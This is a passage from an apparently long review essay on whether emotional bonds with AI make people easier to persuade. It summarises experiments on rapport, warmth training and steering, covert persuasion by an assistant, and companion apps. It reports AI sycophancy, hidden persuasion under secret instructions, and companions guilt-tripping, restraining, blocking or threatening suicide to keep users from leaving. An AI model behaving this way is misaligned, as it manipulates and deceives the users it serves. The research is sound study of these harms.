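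The partners' answers in the exchange were all written in advance. Other students wrote some of them, and PaLM 2, a Google model now long outdated, wrote the rest while playing invented students. Participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping.

After the personal questions, students who believed that their partner was human felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48 out of 9) than to the real people (3.85). After small talk, the difference was not significant. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people than the real people's answers, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more.

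The researchers told some students that their partner was an AI, whether or not that was true. These students ended up feeling less close to their partner, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 among those who thought their partner was human. They also wrote shorter answers, so they may have put less effort into the exchange. But students who knew they had an AI partner still moved about one picture closer to it during the conversation.

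The answers were written in advance, so no partner could respond to anything a student said. Reading someone else's disclosures was apparently enough to produce some closeness, much as watching a single candid YouTube video was in the experiment by Lotun and colleagues. A chatbot that replies to the user might produce more closeness.

In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Jung and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations in which 170 people talked to chatbots about their worries at work. People felt more rapport with a chatbot that had an invented life story about overcoming a similar problem than with one that had no such story. It also did better than a chatbot that made only generic remarks about having felt the same way. The shared experience was fictional, which comes close to the trickery that some philosophers call manipulation. But users had chosen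 the character from five profiles, so they had some reason to know that it was made up.

Neither study measured persuasion. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to use a game in which participants could entrust real money to their partner, but 47.4 percent handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups. Their results show that rapport with an AI can form within 15 minutes, but not that it makes people more willing to comply with its requests.

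### Whether rapport changes opinions

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, did measure both. In two experiments with a total of 1,035 Americans, they identified whether each person's most extreme view was on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation or energy policy. A chatbot then argued against that view, and the participant had to send it at least six messages.

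One chatbot was blunt. Another acknowledged the participant's position, hedged its own claims and asked questions to show that it was listening. A control group chatted with an AI about firefighters. The table gives the differences between the listening chatbot and the blunt one in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Advantage of the listening chatbot |
|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion on the issue | about 0 |
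| Warmer feelings toward people who disagree | 0.55 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | 1.35 |

Compared with the control group, both chatbots made opinions less extreme by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Listening therefore had no detectable effect on how much people changed their minds, but it had a very large effect on whether they wanted to come back.

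Unlike the emojis, this manipulation clearly changed how people experienced the conversation. Participants felt that the listening chatbot listened far better, and they reported more shared warmth with it. When canvassers talked with people about immigration over video, good listening also improved people's opinion of the canvasser but didn't make the story more persuasive. Liking a persuader and agreeing with them seem to be fairly separate, at least within one conversation.

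The evidence that either chatbot moderated opinions comes from combining the two experiments, since opinions did not differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment alone. The listening chatbot may also have made a weaker case, because it hedged and spent part of each message asking questions. If so, the weaker case could have cancelled out any persuasion that rapport added. The same problem affects the finding that AI does worse when it uses deep canvassing.

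People's willingness to return supports the idea that a bond acts as a channel. But Hruschka and Appel only asked people whether they would like another conversation, and did not check whether anyone came back without being paid.

### Taking the rapport away

Other researchers have instead removed features from an AI that was already persuasive. *Just the facts* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy theories. The researchers compared eight versions of the conversation. In one, the AI supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade. In another, participants knew that it was trying to change their minds. Every version reduced belief except the one in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

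Nothing limited how friendly that version could be, so friendliness without evidence was not enough to weaken a conspiracy belief. This doesn't extend to every subject, because chatbots told to avoid facts still won over some voters in the election experiments. A voter can choose a candidate for many reasons, but someone who believes the moon landings were faked usually has specific claims in mind that need an answer.

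David Rand, who has worked on several studies of these conversations, described a more direct test to Nieman Lab. The AI was normally very polite and did a lot to build rapport. When the researchers told it to stop and present only the facts, Rand said, it worked just as well.

Telling people that their conversation partner is an AI or a human provides another indirect test of whether closeness matters to persuasion. If it does, the AI label should make the partner less persuasive, because it made Kleinert and colleagues' students feel less close. But in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, the conversations worked with either label. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. The label may reduce an AI's influence, but that influence doesn't depend on passing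 for human. However, debates about conspiracy theories are not intimate, so there may have been little closeness for the label to reduce.

### An icebreaker with a fellow listener

The partial exception is an experiment in which people built rapport with an AI that wasn't the persuader. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener. Yuu expressed scepticism at first, then switched to agreeing in the third of five rounds in two groups and remained sceptical in the other.

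Some participants first had a friendly five-round chat with Yuu, which talked about itself, showed empathy and asked questions. The persuader took no part in this icebreaker. The table shows how much people's attitudes to healthy eating changed, compared with people who talked only to the persuader. The differences are in points on a five-point scale.

| Group | Difference from the persuader alone |
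|---|---|
| Icebreaker, then Yuu agreed | +0.27 |
| No icebreaker, Yuu agreed | −0.16 |
| Icebreaker, then Yuu stayed unconvinced | −0.36 |

Among people who saw Yuu change its mind, those who had met it first changed their attitudes significantly more. This fits the idea that people are more inclined to follow someone they have got to know. But even the group whose attitudes changed most did not change significantly more than people who had talked to the persuader alone. One reason is that Yuu's early doubts made people more resistant, so its change of mind partly just undid that resistance.

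The icebreaker may also have worked for a reason other than rapport. Its topic was exercise, sleep or cleaning, whichever the participant had rated worst in their life. Five rounds of discussing their poor sleep, for example, could make participants more receptive to advice about healthy living. An icebreaker on an unrelated topic, such as films, would have been a better test of rapport.

People also did not find the persuader more convincing after the icebreaker, even though their attitudes changed more. If the effect is real, it suggests a kind of influence that one-to-one experiments miss. An AI companion might influence its user by appearing to adopt a habit or change its mind, without arguing for anything. Sasaki and Inaba measured only what people said they would like to do, so it's unclear whether anyone ate differently afterwards.

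### Warmth changes what the AI says

Yazan and colleagues kept the assistant's arguments fixed to isolate the effect of its style. Companies that build friendly chatbots don't hold arguments fixed, and training a model to be warm can also change the content of its answers.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

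On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. In an example from the researchers' institute, most models answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might treat the idea as plausible (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

The gap also depended on what the user said. When the researchers added a sentence to the question stating a false belief held by the user, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Agreeing with users instead of correcting them is known as sycophancy. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but expressions of closeness to the AI did not significantly widen the gap.

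Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely reduced the gap. All but the smallest warm model also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests might not notice the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

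The researchers suspect that models learn this from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If so, the habit is not inevitable. Good therapists can disagree kindly, and developers could train models on examples of that.

No users took part in these tests, so they show what warm models say but not whether people believe it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people do. In the study, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot sometimes chose a mosquito instead of the correct answer, a tigress from Champawat. Participants could look anything up, yet they agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral chatbot's.

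In the flood-barrier experiment, by contrast, warmth had no detectable effect on decisions. The results may differ because few people know the answer to an obscure trivia question, and a friendly tone might sway their answers when they have little other information, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

A warm chatbot could therefore mislead people in two ways, by making more mistakes and by making them easier to accept. Nobody has yet tested the two effects together, because the researchers who ran the quiz fixed the share of wrong answers in advance.

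Sycophancy also differs from the persuasion in most of these experiments because the AI moves toward the user's position instead of trying to change it. An AI that avoids contradicting people would be bad at talking them out of a conspiracy theory, and perhaps at selling them an idea they dislike. It influences people by confirming what they already believe or intend, as when Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion praised his plan to kill the Queen.

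## Experiments that last for weeks

The AI experiments described so far took about an hour at most, which is too short for a lasting bond to form. Other research groups have had people use the same AI for days or weeks, and found that a system's design can make people more attached to it. They also found that an assistant people have used for weeks can slightly shift their opinions without telling them. But none of these groups has reported whether attached people are easier to persuade.

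### An AI that seeks a relationship at five strengths

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

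The AI was a version of Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta, and the researchers could set how strongly it sought a relationship. They calculated a list of numbers, called a steering vector, from about 16,000 training examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector to the numbers the model computes from text before it replies made the AI joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the AI cold and formal.

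The five strengths were −1 (the whole vector subtracted), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (the whole vector added). At 0, the model behaved as usual.

The researchers steered the models rather than telling them to be friendly, because users can undo such an instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" changed the behaviour of instructed models by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, but that of steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

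The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI about either emotional and personal matters or UK politics. For half of the participants, the AI remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most of the results.

### How attached people became

The table compares people whose AI sought a relationship (strengths 0.5 and 1) with people whose AI avoided one (−0.5 and −1). All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

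| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.93 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 |

The comparison is with a deliberately distant AI, so a company that made an ordinary assistant friendlier would probably see smaller differences.

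Separation distress is the outcome closest to attachment in the strict sense. Participants rated once a week how sad they were that their conversations with the AI were finished. One question about sadness can't establish that someone is attached, and it doesn't cover the safe haven or the secure base. But Kirk and colleagues assigned the strengths at random, so they can say that the AI's behaviour caused the difference, which can't be established by surveying people who chose their own companion app.

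At the end of the month, the researchers also told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing extra, yet 44 percent did it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study. The AI's relationship-seeking made no significant difference on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

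Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5, and the full-strength AI put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like their AI at a strength of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to zero. A general-purpose assistant might therefore encourage some attachment even if its maker doesn't sell it as a companion.

### Liking the AI less and missing it more

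At first, people found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging than the distant one by 11 points. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking AI less engaging and the distant one more so. With both versions, people also felt less understood by the AI each week.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with a relationship-seeking AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In 23 percent of participants, sadness about parting grew while enjoyment of the AI fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking AI instead of a distant one, one more person will show this pattern.

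A single conversation therefore gives a misleading picture of a friendly AI, because it shows how much people enjoy the AI at first but not how reluctant they later become to give it up. The AI's influence could also change over time, depending on why people follow it. If they follow it because they enjoy its company, its influence should fade over the month. If they follow it because they don't want to lose it, its influence could grow even as the conversations become dull, as in the philosophers' example of a patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with the doctor.

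### Advice, secrets and beliefs about consciousness

Reliance is the outcome in the table closest to influence. The measure combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice. Only the second is about influence, and participants reported on themselves. The 2.71-point effect was also only just statistically significant. The subject of the conversations had an effect about three times as large, with reliance 8.61 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics. Conversations about personal matters, such as a difficult boss, produce more advice to act on than debates about government policy do.

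A bond might help an AI indirectly, by getting people to reveal things it can later use. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI made people more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. But the average comfort rating across all versions was 68 out of 100, so people seem fairly willing to confide even in a cold AI.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is more surprising, because the AI was not assigned the goal of convincing people that AI is conscious. After a month with a relationship-seeking AI, participants were 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious and have feelings, though most still thought they are not. A single session had no detectable effect (0.88 points), but the researchers didn't ask those participants until a month later, and a brief effect could have worn off by then.

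The bond alone may have changed this belief without any attempt at persuasion, but a simpler explanation is that people came to believe what they kept hearing. The relationship-seeking AI expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own in about 20 conversations. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bond from that of the repeated claims, because the steering vector produced both. Either way, the belief could make later manipulation easier, since a companion's plea not to be left alone has more force with a user who thinks the companion can suffer.

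### Persuasion results that are still to come

None of these outcomes shows whether attached people are easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues collected data on this question, but the published paper doesn't include the results, which they plan to report separately. Each week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In a third task, they discussed whether they would keep taking part in the study. In the political conversations, the AI argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after.

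The weekly tasks could be especially useful for distinguishing the effect of a friendly style from that of a bond. If people gave more to charity in the first week after talking to the relationship-seeking AI than after talking to the distant one, its friendly style might be the reason. If the difference then grew from week to week, a developing bond would be a more likely explanation, because the style stayed the same.

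*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter Google DeepMind experiment, with data from 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Participants felt closer to the AI with each session and became more willing to take its advice. Relative to how much people's answers varied, closeness rose more than twice as fast as willingness to take advice.

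The two trends don't show that closeness made people take the advice. Over the same five days, participants also came to see the AI as more competent and useful, which is a good reason to take its advice even without feeling close to it. The researchers tried to vary closeness by giving some people an AI that remembered them or knew their answers to a long questionnaire, but people felt no closer to these versions than to one that knew nothing about them. At first, they were also less willing to take advice from the personalized versions, perhaps because an AI that seems to know a stranger well is off-putting.

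At the end of the experiment, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to think of new uses for a household object, and the AI offered suggestions, including impossible ones. Participants believed they could lose part of a bonus for accepting impossible suggestions. Personalisation did not affect how many of these they accepted. It had not affected closeness either, so this result can't show whether closeness makes people less critical.

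### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion over a long period by an ordinary assistant rather than a companion. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences.

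Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant by doing paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip. Over that time, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Jones and colleagues found that people start with high trust in an AI adviser and then lose it, but the adviser in that study was often wrong. Trust in an assistant that mostly does its job can apparently still grow a little.

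The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could bring up UBI only where the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same assistant without these instructions. During the final survey, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

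The table gives the shift toward the AI's side. The second row converts the researchers' five-point scale to 100 points for comparison with other experiments. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a 0 to 100 scale | about 1 point | about 12 points |
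| Change in the share backing $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of two months of hidden arguments. The lower end of the interval for the hidden arguments is almost zero, so their true effect could be negligible. The weekly surveys also didn't show opinions drifting further over time.

### Familiarity or delivery

The assistant hardly ever argued its case, so it doesn't follow that familiarity with an AI adds little to its influence. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of the participants in this group had never seen it do so. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40 percent of the group still never saw the assistant mention UBI. On average, the assistant argued its assigned side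 in 1.2 conversations per person over the whole period.

The lack of openings does not fully explain why the hidden arguments had so little effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that among people who received the arguments because of the group they were in, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations (interval 0.00 to 0.14), still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for UBI later received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

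Velez and colleagues think a passing mention is a much weaker message than a sustained conversation. The sentences about UBI came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The effect may also have worn off between mentions. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and these people may have differed from the other participants.

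An earlier trial on the same platform supports this explanation. In its third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, the assistant had secret instructions to stress social media's benefits for mental health, while for others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So the assistant could covertly change people's minds when the subject was sure to come up.

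None of this isolates the effect of familiarity. The open conversation was with a chatbot new to participants, while the hidden arguments came from an assistant they had used for up to three months. The two also differed in length and frankness. To measure what familiarity adds, the researchers would have needed another group in which the familiar assistant argued openly.

The hidden arguments had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 on the others, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Trust in a trip-planning assistant is also very different from emotional attachment, and nothing suggests that participants turned to it for comfort.

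The experiment therefore shows that covert persuasion is hard to deliver, but provides little evidence about what a bond would add to it. It does weaken one version of the argument that a bond works as a channel, because regular contact is not much use to a persuader whose subject rarely comes up. In the invented drinks-tax example, the AI argued for something on one in five of the days when people opened the app. In this experiment, people were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but the assistant found an opening in only about one in 29 conversations.

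A company could tell its AI to bring up politics more often or to push harder, but users might notice. Even with the study's restrained instructions, participants were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it. An emotional bond could make users more forgiving or less likely to notice. Some goals also don't depend on a particular topic coming up. For example, an AI with the goal of keeping users online can pursue it whenever they try to leave.

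### Four weekly debates in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on a more open kind of repeated persuasion. It describes 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who each talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same AI model and the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation.

The conversations were debates. Participants had to open with at least 50 words, and the website encouraged them to challenge the AI. The AI had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message and never to let the participant change the subject. After ten turns, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion, how convinced they still were of their original arguments, and how human the AI had seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would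 keep rather than give to a related charity.

Carrillo and colleagues published the data without analyzing how persuasion changed over the four weeks. The dataset could still help answer that question, because participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in language models before every conversation. One item was about whether they would feel uncomfortable if their interactions with such a model suddenly stopped, which resembles separation distress. Other researchers could check whether people whose trust rose in one week reported changing their minds more in the next. They might also find that influence fades with repetition, as Claude's did over the rounds of the quiz described earlier.

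The data can't show what a bond does, however. Every participant debated an AI, so there was no control group, and the researchers didn't vary how friendly the AI was. Participants also rated how much they had changed their minds, which is less reliable than asking for their opinion before and after. Only 29 percent of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset, and those who completed four long debates probably liked the AI more than those who gave up. Four debates in a month are also unlikely to create much of a bond, particularly when the AI begins by listing the flaws in their argument.

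### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether a bond amplifies persuasion by running the hypothetical drinks-tax experiment with all four groups. Before the persuasion attempt, half of the participants would spend a month with a relationship-seeking AI and half with a distant one.

The month before the attempt is necessary because bonds take time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) says people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool also settled after the first week. But *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people who already had an AI companion did not start responding to a new chatbot more as they did to their companion until the third week. So four weeks seems a sensible minimum.

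Both versions of the AI would have to present the same arguments. This is difficult because increasing the strength of Kirk and colleagues' steering vector made the AI more sycophantic, much as training for warmth does. Researchers could solve the problem by writing the arguments in advance, as Yazan and colleagues did for the flood-barrier experiment.

It would also help to have an unfamiliar chatbot make the argument to some participants. If a month with a relationship-seeking AI made people easier for any chatbot to persuade, it would have changed their attitude to AI in general. If only their own AI became more persuasive, their bond with it would be the likelier cause. Testing manipulation this way would raise an ethical problem, because researchers would be encouraging an attachment in order to exploit it.

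### How many people it would take

Suppose a bond adds 2 points to the effect of a persuasion attempt, and opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25. As in the drinks-tax example, the estimate of what the bond adds combines the random error of four averages. With *n* people in each group, each average has a variance of 25²/*n*. The four variances add up to 2,500/*n*, so the standard error of the estimate is the square root of that, 50/√*n*.

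Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a conventional significance test. This requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 to pass the test, plus 0.84 to pass it 80 percent of the time). Setting 2 equal to 2.8 × 50/√*n* gives √*n* = 70, so each of the four groups needs 4,900 people, for a total of 19,600. Detecting an 8-point effect of the persuasion attempt itself requires only about 150 people in each of two groups, by the same method.

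Asking people for their opinion beforehand would greatly reduce the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final opinions comes from differences in initial opinions. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's view of universal basic income, as well as other characteristics. Their standard error was 0.018, roughly half what would be expected with groups of that size without adjustment. A study that halves its standard error this way needs only a quarter as many people for the same precision.

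| Average amount the bond adds | People per group | With a similar adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,225 | about 300 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | about 1,200 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | about 4,900 |

The last row matters because not everyone who gets a relationship-seeking AI will form a bond with it. If the bond adds 2 points for those who do, but only half of the participants form one because of the AI they were given, the group averages will differ by 1 point. Detecting that difference would take four times as many people as detecting a 2-point difference. This dilution is a serious concern because Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking AI raised separation distress by only 6 points out of 100.

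With the adjustment, an experiment designed to detect an average of 2 points would need about 4,900 people to finish it. About 90 percent of Kirk and colleagues' participants stayed to the end. At that rate, the experiment would have to start with nearly 5,500 people, 2.7 times as many as Kirk and colleagues had. That would be expensive, but a large laboratory or a government institute could afford it.

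Kirk and colleagues' unpublished persuasion data may give an earlier, rougher answer. About 800 people in their study used a relationship-seeking AI and about 800 used a distant one. On an opinion scale with the same spread, comparing the two groups could detect a difference of about 3.5 points in how far the AI moved people's opinions, or about half that if their earlier opinions were measured well.

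## Companion apps and the people attached to them

Someone who has talked to an AI partner every night for a year is probably more attached to it than a research participant can become in a month of ten-minute sessions. Companion apps are built to encourage such bonds, and most of their makers earn more when users stay. But the best experiments study people who have just started using the chatbot. People with lasting bonds appear mainly in interviews, surveys and court papers, which can't isolate the bond's effect.

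### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations with three chatbots for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found such goodbyes in 23.2 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, which dates from 2008, and in just under 12 percent of those with two newer AI companions. People who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and in some of the longest conversations more than half did. An app can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that one of its more engaged users is about to leave.

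The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers read all 1,200 to look for emotional manipulation.

They found manipulation in 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, or 37.4 percent. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. In a talk announced in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), De Freitas still put the overall rate at more than a third.

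The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
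| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

These replies came after only four exchanges, so users don't have to be attached to an app to receive them. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for such replies or the models had learned to produce them in training. On Character.ai, users may also be responsible, since they create the characters. The way an app makes money doesn't fully explain the differences in rates between apps, since Chai carries advertisements and sells extras but had the lowest rate of the five.

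### Whether the replies keep people talking

To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion they had built. The software then prompted participants to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

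The middle columns of the table show what they did next. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
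| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer than the neutral one. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is so large partly because most people who got the neutral reply left immediately. People who got the fear-of-missing-out reply sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

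The neutral farewell also gave people nothing to answer, since Jessie only wished them a calm and peaceful day. A friendly question without emotional pressure, such as whether they had plans for the evening, might also have kept some of them chatting. The researchers didn't test one, so part of the effect may come from the habit of answering when spoken to.

Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger was linked to sending more messages after all five tactics, but not to spending more time, which suggests that people sent quick retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

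The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they answered politely. When Jessie said it feared being left alone again, one participant assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Politeness toward a near-stranger may therefore give an app some of the influence that people usually attribute to an emotional bond.

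The fear-of-missing-out reply was the most effective and the least risky for the company. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but reading it made them no more inclined to quit the app. Replies in which the companion acted needy or tried to restrain the user did put people off. According to the HBS AI Institute, the research also found that curiosity draws people in less when they sense an intent to manipulate them. This fits Friestad and Wright's idea that people discount tactics they recognise.

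### Appeals to a bond that hardly exists

A companion can clearly delay someone's departure without an emotional bond. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. But ten extra minutes add little rapport, and this reply is the one least likely to need rapport.

The fear-of-missing-out reply doesn't appeal to a relationship, since anyone can say they have one more thing to mention. "I need you" appeals to one directly, and it gained the app about half a minute, roughly the least of any tactic. About a fifth of the people who answered it pushed back, including one who told Jessie that it was about to stop existing. So an appeal to a relationship had some effect where hardly any relationship existed, but arousing curiosity worked better.

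This ranking might differ among attached users. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter in their experiment, because people usually feel it toward those they are close to. A woman who has confided in a companion for a year has more reason to feel guilty about leaving it, and a plea that irritated people who had just met Jessie might keep her up for an hour. Or she might have heard it so often that she ignores it. Testing this would require randomly varying the farewells that existing users receive, then comparing new users with long-standing ones. App makers could do this easily, but an outside researcher would need their cooperation.

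### Sixteen young adults with AI partners

A study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their AI companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in such a relationship between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read what the AI had written there instead of relying on participants' memories. Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek rather than a companion app.

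The AI often initiated a closer relationship. One woman's relationship began when her chatbot ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". She asked what it meant, and it asked whether she would be willing. A man set up a role-play in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion wrote itself into his bed.

The companions also claimed to need their users. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his problem to the companion's. A woman's companion kept asking her whether she really loved him, and she came to believe that he might feel alive only while they were talking.

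One woman's Character.AI companion began to insult her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the AI playing that role rather than from a company's plan to keep her using the app.

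In these examples the companion uses the user's affection to get more conversation, which maintains the affection, so the bond is both the means of influence and its aim. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", features that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The link to revenue was clearest on the app BIMOBIMO, where one woman's companion would block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay.

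Sometimes the influence went beyond keeping the conversation going. One woman told her companion about her human boyfriend, and it responded with jealousy. She started calling him her "boy best friend", and the companion responded a little better. She had changed her behaviour without being convinced of anything, and it is hard to imagine a chatbot she had started using that afternoon putting the same pressure on her. Another participant's companion told her that giving up when things got hard was a smart way of protecting herself. After that, she trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often.

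### Why people left and came back

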